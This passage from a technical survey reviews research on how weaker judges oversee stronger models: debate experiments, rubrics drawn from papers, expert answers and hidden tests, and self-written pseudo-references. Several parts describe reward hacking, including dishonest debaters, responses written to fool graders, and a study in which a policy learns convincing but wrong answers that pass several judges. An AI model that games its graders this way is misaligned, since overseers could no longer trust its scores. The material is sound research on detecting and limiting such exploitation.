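It is also doubtful that people gained from the debaters' superior reasoning. One pair of statements concerns whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Nobody can deduce the answer from the question. Opus 4.5 presumably knew such facts from its training and the people did not, so its advantage was largely information, even though the experimenters gave the debaters no document. The model judges had probably learned many of the same facts,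 which would explain both their high starting accuracy and their small gains. Carro and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

The same caution applies to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Both experiments are encouraging for people who want help with unfamiliar facts, but neither isolates how much a better reasoner can help a worse one.

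If the facts in a debate are invented, the judge cannot already know them from training. In a small experiment posted on a forum in 2026, two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three fictional worlds, whose descriptions the judge could not read. The judge could ask another model a fixed number of yes/no questions about the text, so the experimenter could adjust the knowledge gap as well as the judge's capability. With no questions allowed, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of debates before a 70B judge and 18.6% before an 8B judge. Allowing two questions raised these figures to 9.4% and 26.1%. Judges sometimes asked about a true but irrelevant claim and then trusted the debater who had made it, or treated a "no" about a minor detail as a refutation. When allowed twenty questions, the 70B judge made no mistakes in 39 debates. The judge's capability mattered more than limited access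 to the text, but the experiment did not test how often judges would have picked the right answer without a debate, and the wrong answers may have been easy to spot.

### Code and logic problems

On programming and logic puzzles, the judge can see everything it needs, so the debaters' only possible advantage is skill. In early experiments, Elasky and Nakasako let debaters choose their own positions on such tasks, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the debaters' answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible.

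Later in 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal changed the format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solves the problem and defends its solution. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The score is macro-F1, the average of the judge's F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect solutions.

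| Stronger model / judge | Task | Problems solved alone | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge did its own checking, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
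| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped three of the five pairs by a wide margin, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Debate mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. A capability gap can therefore produce a benefit when nothing is hidden from the judge.

The difference in solve accuracy does not predict which pairs benefit. It was 13 points for the smaller Qwen pair, which gained nothing, and under 9 points for the larger one. The benefit depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic had almost no such advantage, and the judges also tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Five pairs are too few to separate these two explanations, and Elasky and colleagues treat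 the pattern as a hypothesis.

*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, describes one case in which the critic helped the judge. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s. (A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it.) The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, reached when all other nodes hang directly from the root, so that the root's subtree has size n and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has size 1. The proposer's program rejected only sums below n, so it would accept n = 3 and s = 3 although the minimum is 5. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge derived it again, traced the small example and rejected the program.

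In one failed case, the critic correctly warned that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly stated in its table of checks that the program had a special rule for n = 0.

For the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's. The judge mostly adopted the critic's verdict, so anyone who already trusted the critic could have used that verdict directly. A judge is useful because the critic may be dishonest or mistaken, but these experiments tested only critics that were free to say what they believed.

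One message from the critic produced the whole gain, and rebuttals made no measurable difference. Rebuttals may matter more when the judge is weaker and the debaters are still learning. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to under fifty words. Training then went better with a critic than without one, and better still when the first debater could reply. The reply had brought no advantage with the ordinary judge.

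### What carries over to rubrics

When a debater's advantage comes from a hidden text, the judge can verify its quotations easily. A text search shows whether a quoted sentence is in the story, and the judge needs no skill to rely on the result, though an accurate quotation can still mislead if the debater leaves out the next line. A stronger model's reasoning can't be checked by such a search. The judge could confirm the critic's claim about trees because a three-node example was enough. It could not do the same for a long proof or for an expert's sense that an experiment will fail, and in the logic debates judges went wrong even when each step was simple. The 28-point gains on QuALITY are therefore a poor guide to how much a more capable rubric author can help.

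This contrast applies only partly to rubrics written from a reference answer. The judge usually sees only the criterion, such as "about 150 mEq", and has to trust it, whoever wrote it. But an auditor can check the criterion against the reference answer, much as the program checks a quotation against the story, whereas if the author derived the figure without a reference, the auditor has to redo the derivation.

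A rubric also has no opponent. For the tree problem, a capable author could write "rejects any sum below 2n − 1", and the judge would only have to check whether the program does so. That could help a judge too weak to derive the minimum, which is an advantage over debate. But if the author mistakenly wrote "below n", a judge following the rubric would approve the faulty program, and no other model would object. In the DeepMind experiments, an opponent helped most when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer. Rubrics lack that protection, so it is harder to decide whether to trust one from a stronger author.

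A rubric author usually writes before any response exists, so it also has to anticipate failures that a critic could simply point out. An author that solves the tree problem will find the minimum without seeing a response, but it may not think to require correct behaviour at n = 0. But an author that has seen no responses cannot tailor its criteria to make a particular wrong response look good, as a dishonest debater can with its arguments. The lack of rebuttals may not matter much either, since they added little in the code and logic experiments.

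Elasky and colleagues suggest mathematics graded with rubrics as the next test. In their pilot debates on olympiad problems, models often reached the correct final answer through nonsensical steps, so a critic could expose bad reasoning even though the answer was right. If a rubric also gave points for the steps, such criticism would affect the score, and each rubric item is a small claim that a judge can in principle check.

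## Training systems whose rubrics come from papers, experts or hidden tests

A model that grades responses from a copy of itself is no more capable than that copy. If training on its grades still improves the copy, then either checking a response is easier than writing one, or the grader has information that the copy lacks. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, gave the grader such information by extracting rubrics from published papers. They wanted to train a model to write research plans, which no program can check and which can take months to carry out.

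### Research plans graded by a copy of the planner

The method has four steps:

1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three insights in it. For each insight it writes a research goal (the problem as the researchers originally faced it), 15 rubric items and a short reference solution.
2. Claude-4-Sonnet cuts each rubric to ten items and selects the best of the candidate tasks, so that each paper contributes one.
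3. The policy, Qwen-3-30B, sees only the goal and writes eight plans, with a penalty for any plan over 750 words.
4. A frozen copy of the untrained Qwen-3-30B grades the plans. It sees the rubric, the reference solution and seven general guidelines, for example that a plan should be specific and have no overlooked flaws. A plan satisfies a rubric item only if the relevant part violates none of the guidelines, and the reward is the share of items satisfied.

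One goal is to create a system that improves the documentation of software tools by learning from language models' attempts to use the tools. Both the goal and the first rubric item require the system to be fully automated. Another item requires the system to decide when to stop editing by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation. The goal does not mention this, so the policy has to come up with an idea that the rubric gives to the grader.

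Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave it an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the untrained model's plan. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the untrained model's twice. They rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan. However, they usually found the untrained model's plans more feasible and clearer to execute.

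The judge had no capability advantage here, but Llama-4-Maverick, which wrote the rubrics, may have had one. It is much larger than the policy, and some of its own knowledge could have entered the rubrics along with information from the paper. Goel and colleagues also used a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, to help decide when to stop training. The frozen copy's grades kept rising throughout training, but Claude-4-Sonnet's stopped rising after about 120 steps, so they used the model from step 100. They point out that developers of a frontier model would need human experts for this check, because no stronger model would exist.

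Further experiments with a smaller policy, Qwen-3-4B, indicate roughly how much the papers contributed. The 30B model graded the plans during training, and Claude-4-Sonnet graded the final results.

| What the grader used in training | Rubric items satisfied |
|---|---|
| No training | 12.0% |
| General guidelines only | 20.9% |
| Paper's rubric only | 19.8% |
| Both | 29.7% |

The general guidelines, which contain nothing from any particular paper, produced half of the total gain of 17.7 points, and adding the papers' rubrics produced the other half. Training the policy to imitate the reference solutions lowered its score to 3.4%. The solutions were poor examples to copy because Llama-4-Maverick had left out many details when it summarised the papers. They satisfied only 24.1% of the items, less than the trained policy's plans did.

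The policy seems to have learned general habits more than facts. A model trained on medical papers scored 15% higher, in relative terms, than the untrained model on machine-learning goals. On goals from recent preprints, it even did better than the model trained on preprints. Medical facts are little help in designing a machine-learning experiment, but the habit of including controls is useful in both fields. Goel and colleagues accept that their training may mostly elicit planning abilities the model already had.

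### Rewards for restating the question

The requirement of full automation illustrates an objection that Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) raise in *PaperGym*. If the question and the criteria come from the same content, a model can raise its reward by paraphrasing the question. They asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which criteria in several datasets it could infer directly from the question. It judged that it could infer 31.3% of the criteria for the machine-learning goals of Goel and colleagues, 34.1% for their preprint goals and 11.9% for HealthBench.

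A criterion that repeats the question gives the grader no privileged information, but it can still be useful because models often ignore constraints stated in the question. The experts in the co-scientist study favoured the trained model most often on whether a plan addressed the goal's requirements (77% of comparisons). Some of the model's improvement may therefore come from better attention to the question, which a rubric author could encourage without having read the paper.

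To reduce this leakage, Wang and colleagues divide each paper into its goal, background, method and experimental design. They write the question from the goal and background, and the reference answer from the method and experimental design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then writes one set of criteria from the question alone and another from the question and the reference answer. It merges the two sets and keeps the ten most important criteria. Only 3.7% of the resulting criteria leak.

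The drawback of this remedy is that a criterion nobody could infer from the question may express an important insight, or only an incidental choice like those that *Rubricon* found in criteria based on experts' answers. GPT-5.1 satisfied 37% of the criteria on the test of methods and 34% on the test of experimental design, compared with 62% on the machine-learning goals of Goel and colleagues. The new tests may be harder, but they probably also penalise some good plans for differing from the paper.

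Wang and colleagues also varied the rubric's author and what it saw, which few training studies do. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B with each set of rubrics and tested it on both new benchmarks:

| Rubric author | Criteria written from | Methods | Experimental design |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 10.8 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Question only | 13.2 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Question and reference answer | 12.3 | 9.3 |
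| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Both sets merged | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Both sets merged | 12.2 | 9.3 |

The stronger author's reference-free rubrics worked better than the same author's rubrics written with the answer, and better than the weaker author's merged set. Leaving out the answer-based criteria lowered scores by 1.0 and 0.2 points, while switching to the weaker author lowered them by 2.0 and 1.2. In this experiment, the author's capability mattered more than access to the answer.

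The differences are small, though, and Wang and colleagues report no error bars for them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also graded the tests, whose criteria came from the same pipeline, so the results may favour policies trained on its rubrics. Even so, the results indicate that a capable author can work out from the question much of what a plan needs, which contradicts the view that extracting rubrics from papers works only because the author has seen the solution.

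### Letting the model read its own rubric

Another way to measure how much information a rubric gives a model is to put it in the prompt. Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* and graded each response against the same rubric.

| Model | Medical, without → with rubric | Science, without → with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.0 → 71.0 | 31.0 → 62.0 |
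| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0 → 78.0 | 38.0 → 73.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 43.6 → 89.8 | 47.1 → 82.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | 48.4 → 91.6 | 51.5 → 83.6 |

The gains of 43 to 46 points on medical questions are more than ten times the 3.5 points that references added to o3-mini's rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards*, but they mostly measure how well a model can follow a rubric it is shown and then graded on. The score would rise even if the rubric were wrong, like the one with "States 120 minutes" in the leaking tank problem.

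The more capable model seems to have made better use of the medical rubric. The rubric recovered 84% of the points the 8B model was missing, compared with 60% for the 3B model, although the absolute gain hardly varied with model size. The 8B model is also newer and reasons before it answers.

To benefit on new questions, a model has to learn something that remains useful without the rubric. Rezaei and colleagues train a model without a judge, using self-distillation. One copy of the model, the student, writes a response given only the question. A frozen copy, the teacher, is given the question, the rubric and the student's response. At each word of the response, the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

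This raised scores on new questions by an average of 8.8 points in medicine and 3.5 in science, or about 20% and 11% of the gains from reading the rubric. These percentages are rough because the untrained models' starting scores differ between the two sets of measurements. Much of the missing gain probably depends on details of individual questions. A model trained on thousands of rubrics can learn to mention warning signs, but it still needs the knowledge or reasoning ability to identify which ones matter for a new patient.

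Reinforcement learning on the same rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, brought similar gains overall. Replacing that judge with the stronger gpt-oss-120b raised Qwen-2.5-7B's best score from 35.5 to 36.7 in medicine and from 36.3 to 39.2 in science, so the judge's capability can matter even when the rubric stays the same.

An audit of medical claims found that training increased the number of false claims per response, which the rubric scores do not reveal. Before training, responses by Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 15.8 checkable claims, of which 30.5% were false. After reinforcement learning with GPT-4o-mini, they averaged 38.4 claims, of which 45.1% were false, so false claims per response rose from about 5 to 17. With self-distillation, they rose to about 9. A language model checked the claims, so these figures are approximate. False claims probably increased because a rubric mostly rewards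 a response for including the right items and cannot list every false statement that a longer response might add.

### Why rubrics taught more than reference answers

Bablani and colleagues used self-distillation to compare rubrics with reference answers. The teacher saw either the physicians' rubric for a HealthBench question or the benchmark's reference answer. They call the reference answer hard information and the rubric soft information. The table gives the best test score from each kind of training, where 1 is a perfect score.

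| Model | Untrained | Teacher saw reference | Teacher saw rubric | Rubric as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.193 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.274 | 0.347 | 0.268 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.213 | 0.116 |

Reference answers barely helped because they separated the teacher's predictions from the student's mainly on the text of the reference answer, and much less on the student's own response. Bablani and colleagues measured how far the two models' next-word predictions differed using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. On the student's own response, the divergence was 0.33 when the teacher had the rubric and 0.19 when it had the reference. On the reference answer, it was 0.31 with the rubric and 1.67 with the reference.

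A reference therefore changes the teacher's predictions greatly, but mainly for text that follows the reference's wording, which the student seldom produces. Suppose the reference for the user with ear pain opens by asking about fever, and the student opens with a paragraph on swimmer's ear. The reference then gives the teacher little guidance on how to continue that paragraph, but the instruction to discuss several possible causes, including earwax, still applies.

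The reference also made the teacher undervalue other good responses. With the reference in its prompt, the teacher assigned tokens (words or parts of words) in the reference answer about 3.3 times the probability, on average, of tokens in other responses that satisfied the rubric. With the rubric in its prompt, it assigned the reference only half the probability of the others.

The advantage of rubrics depends on this training method. When the student learned from responses the teacher had written, rubrics and references led to almost the same score (0.154 and 0.156), both below the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's 0.169. The experiment therefore does not show that rubrics generally contain more information than reference answers.

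Another reason to be careful with the HealthBench result is that physicians working on one benchmark wrote both the training and test rubrics. A teacher with a rubric can therefore pass on what those physicians reward, which the reference answers convey poorly, as Dhole's results showed. In a second experiment, Bablani and colleagues trained on science questions from one dataset and tested on another with its own criteria. They also used better references, each the best of six answers by GPT-5.1. The score rose from 57.4% to 66.6% with rubrics and to 64.2% with references. References now provided about three quarters of the gain that rubrics did, so most of the earlier difference disappeared.

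### Hiding the expected answer from the scoring model

Someone who has a correct answer must also decide whether to show it to the model that scores responses. Judges often do better with a reference, but a model given the expected answer may report finding it in a response that never states it. The system in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, which trains models to answer questions about images, avoids this for criteria with an exact target. A language model extracts the value from the response without being given the target, and an ordinary program then compares the two. In the tank problem, the language model would extract "120 minutes" and the program would reject it because the target is 150.

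An audit compared this arrangement with one in which the scoring model could see the targets. It used 1,000 deliberately bad responses and measured how often they received undeserved credit.

| Type of bad response | Target hidden | Target visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |

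On normal responses, accuracy was almost the same (95.0% with the target hidden and 94.6% with it visible). Even a few points of accuracy matter in reinforcement learning, because the policy can learn to exploit such errors. Hiding the target works only for criteria that a program can check, such as a number, a time or a position in an image. For other criteria, the system still gives a judge the reference text.

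In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) hide the answer from the rubric's author but show it to the judge. They created 310 tasks by removing one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers. An AI agent receives the paper without the figure and has an hour to reproduce the experiment, on a smaller scale if necessary. Claude Opus 4.7 writes the rubric, also without seeing the figure, so that the criteria concern the paper's scientific claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. The judge, GPT-5.5, sees the original figure and can inspect and rerun the agent's code.

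They used these rewards to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model that directs GPT-5.5 as a coding tool. The judge scored it above both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of held-out tasks. This is impressive for a small model, but it doesn't show how much the hidden figure helped, because the rubric's author and the judge were also more capable than Faraday.

The rubric may have added little to the judge's agreement with experts. On tasks where a judge with the rubric and a judge with one fixed prompt disagreed most, the rank correlation with expert rankings was 0.19 for the judge with the rubric and 0.15 for the other. Two experts' rankings correlated at only 0.30, so even a perfect judge could not have scored very high. The rubric did make the same judge's repeated verdicts more consistent, which is useful in training.

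### Rubrics compared with hidden unit tests

Software offers a stricter check on reference-free rubrics. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, an agent writes a patch (a change to the code), and hidden unit tests run the program to see whether the patch works. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore the code and write a rubric for each problem. Claude could not see the hidden tests, the human programmer's solution or the later history of the code. The judge, GPT-5, saw only the problem, the rubric and the patch.

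They sampled 16 patches per problem from each of two models and used several methods to choose a patch. The table gives the share of problems whose chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Judge without a rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Judge with the rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
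| Hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The judge with the rubric achieved about 60% of the improvement that the hidden tests made possible. Most of this came from the judge's own ability, and the rubric added 3.5 and 4.0 points. The rubric's author had read the surrounding code, which gave it information the judge lacked. Unlike a reference answer, the existing code is available even for a problem that nobody has solved yet. Stronger authors also wrote more useful rubrics, and the best results came from Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

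Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, tested a similar method on 7,291 patches from fifteen systems. When they compared a patch that passed the tests with one that failed them on the same problem, the rubric scored the passing patch higher about 83% of the time. They also ranked the systems by the rubric scores of their failing patches alone. This ranking almost matched the ranking by share of problems solved (rank correlation 0.968), so the rubrics seem to measure how close a failed attempt came to solving the problem.

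These rubrics are almost reference-free. The author learns only how many lines the human solution changed, L, and aims for about 8 + L/12 criteria, up to 60. A 48-line solution, for example, gives a target of about 12. Gerek and colleagues used test results to improve the author's general instructions, but accuracy was no lower on the problems they left out of this process.

A bigger concern is that the problems and their solutions are public. OpenAI has found evidence that models saw some of them in training, so a rubric author may remember a solution it was never shown. Correct patches that resembled the human solution received higher scores than other correct patches. Either memory or a preference for conventional code could explain this.

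An OpenAI audit of difficult problems found hidden tests that reject valid solutions, for example because they require details missing from the problem description. Tests can also be too lenient. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine patches that passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric, and it classed 54% of the rubric's criticisms as useful. Many of these were about a patch that treated a symptom and missed the underlying cause. The other 46% were of little use, often because the rubric required one particular fix.

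*The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats both tests and rubrics as approximations of what the user wants, which a policy can learn to exploit once it outpaces them. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, gives agents visible tests on most tasks but uses stricter hidden tests for the final score. Hiding tests makes them harder to exploit, but whoever writes them still has to know what correct behaviour is.

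### Answers that somebody had already found

All these systems draw on people who had already solved the problem or knew what a good response should contain, but at different stages. The systems of Goel et al. and Wang et al. need a finished paper to create each task. A published paper also contains information that reasoning about the original question could not supply, because its authors ran the experiments and saw which ideas worked. The co-scientist rubrics exclude specific numerical results, but a criterion about when to stop editing may exist because the researchers saw what happened without such a rule.

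The coding rubrics depend less on existing solutions. Their authors could write nearly the same criteria for an unsolved problem. Only the number of criteria depends on a known solution, and that is easy to replace. But to show that the rubrics work, Raghavendra and colleagues and Gerek and colleagues needed bugs that others had already fixed and tests written for those fixes. An open problem would have no hidden tests to compare a rubric with.

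To go beyond known results, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 invent 20 variants of existing tasks, for example by changing the dataset, so that no published figure existed. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. The researchers caution that they had validated the judge only on ordinary replications, where it could see the published figure.

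## Models that write their own reference answers

If no paper, expert or test suite supplies a reference answer, a model can write its own, called a pseudo-reference. Unlike the references that GPT-4o wrote for weaker judges, a pseudo-reference requires only more computation, not a stronger model.

### One answer merged from eight attempts

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, use pseudo-references to train small models on HealthBench questions. Each training step works as follows:

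1. The policy writes eight responses to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the untrained policy reads the eight responses, without the question, and merges them into one. This is the pseudo-reference.
3. The same frozen copy turns the pseudo-reference into a rubric of at least five yes/no criteria.
4. GPT-4o checks each of the eight responses against the rubric. The reward is the share of criteria met.

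For a user with mildly high blood pressure, the criteria might require a response to acknowledge the symptoms, suggest changes in diet and exercise, recommend seeing a healthcare provider, avoid a definitive diagnosis, and have an empathetic tone. A response that gives a definitive diagnosis but meets the other four criteria scores 4/5 = 0.8.

The table gives test scores under the physicians' rubrics. In the last column, the judge had no rubric and decided only whether a response was equivalent to the pseudo-reference.

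| Policy | Untrained | Own rubrics | Physicians' rubrics | Equivalence to pseudo-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The models' own rubrics worked about as well in training as the physicians' did. Jayalath and colleagues also had Llama write rubrics from the question alone, to measure how much the pseudo-reference contributed. The policy trained with these rubrics scored 0.34, compared with 0.38 when the pseudo-reference was used and 0.29 for the untrained model, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on the pseudo-reference. Each score has a standard error of 0.01, not counting variation between training runs.

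The extra 4 points are close to the 3.5 points that o3-mini's rubrics gained from real reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The two experiments used different policies, authors and judges, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that a reference answer can help an author even when it adds no outside information, because specific criteria are easier to write with a concrete answer in view.

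The system also relies on outside help, because GPT-4o, the training judge, is a much stronger model than the policies it judged. It graded the final test as well, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o accepts. With Llama 3.1 8B as the training judge, the Llama policy scored 0.48, compared with 0.54 when the judge was Llama 3.3 70B. A different and apparently more lenient model graded these two runs. Without the untrained policy's score from that same grader, we can't tell how much a model gains when it does everything itself.

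Other evidence on self-written rubrics is less favourable. In *C2* (2026), a base model wrote rubrics for difficult pairs of responses. Most of these rubrics barely changed a judge's confidence in the correct choice, and the poor ones made the judge less accurate than it was with no rubric.

### What repeated sampling can and cannot add

The eight responses depend only on the question, the model's weights and chance. By the data-processing inequality, a pseudo-reference made from them cannot contain more information about the right answer than the question and the weights do. It can still make that information easier to use, in the sense of V-information, because the model has done eight times as much computation as it would for one response.

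On competition maths, where a program can check the answers, Qwen 3 4B was right 79% of the time with a single attempt. A majority vote over eight attempts was right 81% of the time, and an answer the model merged from the eight was right 85% of the time. Merging only one attempt gave 80%, so the improvement came from comparing attempts rather than from having another try. On about 1% of questions, the merged answer was right although all eight attempts were wrong. In one such case, every attempt contained a calculation error, including one that correctly set up the division of 1/137 + 2i by 1/137 but did not get 1 + 274i. The merging model found the errors and completed the calculation.

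Sampling has a limit, which is easiest to see with majority votes on a question that has two possible answers. If attempts are independent, the chance that the majority is right depends on the chance p that a single attempt is right:

| p | Majority of 9 attempts | Majority of 101 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 98% |
| 40% | 27% | 2% |

When a model uses the majority vote of its own attempts as the reference answer, more attempts make the vote more likely to be right on questions the model usually gets right, and more likely to be wrong on the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error: random variation in sampling, which shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, and the model's bias toward a wrong answer, which more attempts cannot correct. Without outside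 supervision, the model generally cannot identify the questions where it has this bias, because a confident majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

A merged answer can differ from the majority answer, and it was right in more than 80% of the cases where it did. But the eight responses become more alike as training proceeds, until merging them produces little that the policy would not have written anyway. According to Jayalath and colleagues, this limits how much the method can improve a model.

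### Key points from four stronger models

A developer who has stronger models can draw on their answers instead. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses such answers to narrow broad questions such as "explain machine learning", which have so many good answers that a rubric either becomes vague or penalises most of them. Four teacher models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answer each question. A model then extracts key points from their answers, each a single piece of knowledge that a full answer should contain, and rewrites the question as a scenario whose answer is one or two of these points. Next, it compares a teacher's response with the policy's and writes criteria for what the policy left out. A final filter keeps only questions on which the policy passes 20% to 50% of the time.

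One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. When the model rewrote this without key points, it became a question about the limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the rubric required an exact figure from it. All four sample responses failed all six criteria, so they provided no training signal. With key points, the question became a case about a powerlifter whose test result is 1,450 ng/dL, and ten of the thirteen criteria separated the four responses, including whether the response would rule out natural causes.

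This training raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter policy from 71.0 to 76.5 on the difficult prompts of the ArenaHard benchmark. Rubrics for the original questions lowered the score to 68.6. The score was 71.1 with the rewritten questions but without the comparison between teacher and policy. The rubric author evidently needed information about what this policy was missing, in addition to a good answer.

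The teachers' advantage came from their capability, as it did with GPT-4o's references, so a developer training the strongest available model could not get it this way. Nothing outside the models checks the key points, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that signals both written and judged by models may contain correlated errors.

They also distinguish between criteria that contain the knowledge needed for grading and criteria that assume the judge already has it. "Explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" contains the knowledge, while "gives a scientifically accurate explanation" leaves the judge to supply it. Judges agreed more on the first kind (an average κ of 0.72 against 0.61, though the second kind had only 59 examples), and replacing the training judge with a much smaller one made almost no difference to the policy. The rubric author had supplied knowledge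 the judge would otherwise have needed, but the author's errors then also carry over into the judge's grading.

### Training against a judge that has no answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied a judge that had no reference or rubric giving the answer. A Qwen3-4B model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer those it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that left little room for reasoning. After two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed near 20%.

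Other judges, which had played no part in this training, also accepted more of the wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three model families, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

After training with the three-family panel as the reward, the panel accepted 73% of the policy's wrong answers, up from 41% before training. Zhou argues that all these judges score how plausible an answer looks, so one that looks plausible enough gets past them all. The fault lay in the reward, since when the same procedure rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate and accuracy rose by 3 points.

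The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the policy's error rate, because a judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong. When the policy was right 21% of the time, the limit was 79 points and the gap reached 74. When the policy could reason at length and was right 84% of the time, the gap was 9 points. This kind of judge is therefore most dangerous on tasks the policy usually fails.

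### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring helped little, and the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept a response only if the two matched. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the response throughout. The model could solve 93% of these problems, but before this requirement it had not relied on its own solution when it could see a finished answer.

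Some of this improvement may come from having more tokens for reasoning. In a replication with a Gemma policy, the judge that solved the problems itself could write up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge could write only 256.

The commitment also puts a limit on errors. Suppose a response is wrong and the judge accepts it. The judge's own answer must then match the response, so it must be wrong too. Wrong acceptances are therefore a subset of the cases in which the judge fails to solve the problem:

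share of wrong responses accepted ≤ 1 − solve accuracy

Solve accuracy here means accuracy on the problems the evaluated model got wrong, which may be harder than average. The judge must also reach its answer independently of the response. If the response influences it, the judge can be much less accurate than when it works alone, and its accuracy when working alone no longer gives a valid limit.

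A judge with a solve accuracy of 0.93 can accept at most 7% of wrong responses, and one with 0.30 at most 70%. The actual share is usually lower, because a judge that is wrong must also make the same mistake as the response to accept it. The next table assumes that a judge that is wrong makes the same mistake one time in five, and that its solve accuracy is the same whether or not the response is correct.

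| Solve accuracy | Wrong responses accepted, at most | Wrong responses accepted, one in five matching | Correct responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 7% | 1.4% | 93% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 14% | 30% |

Zhou measured 1.2%, close to the 1.4% in this example. Yes/no questions have only one wrong answer, so every error matches and the actual rate equals the limit.

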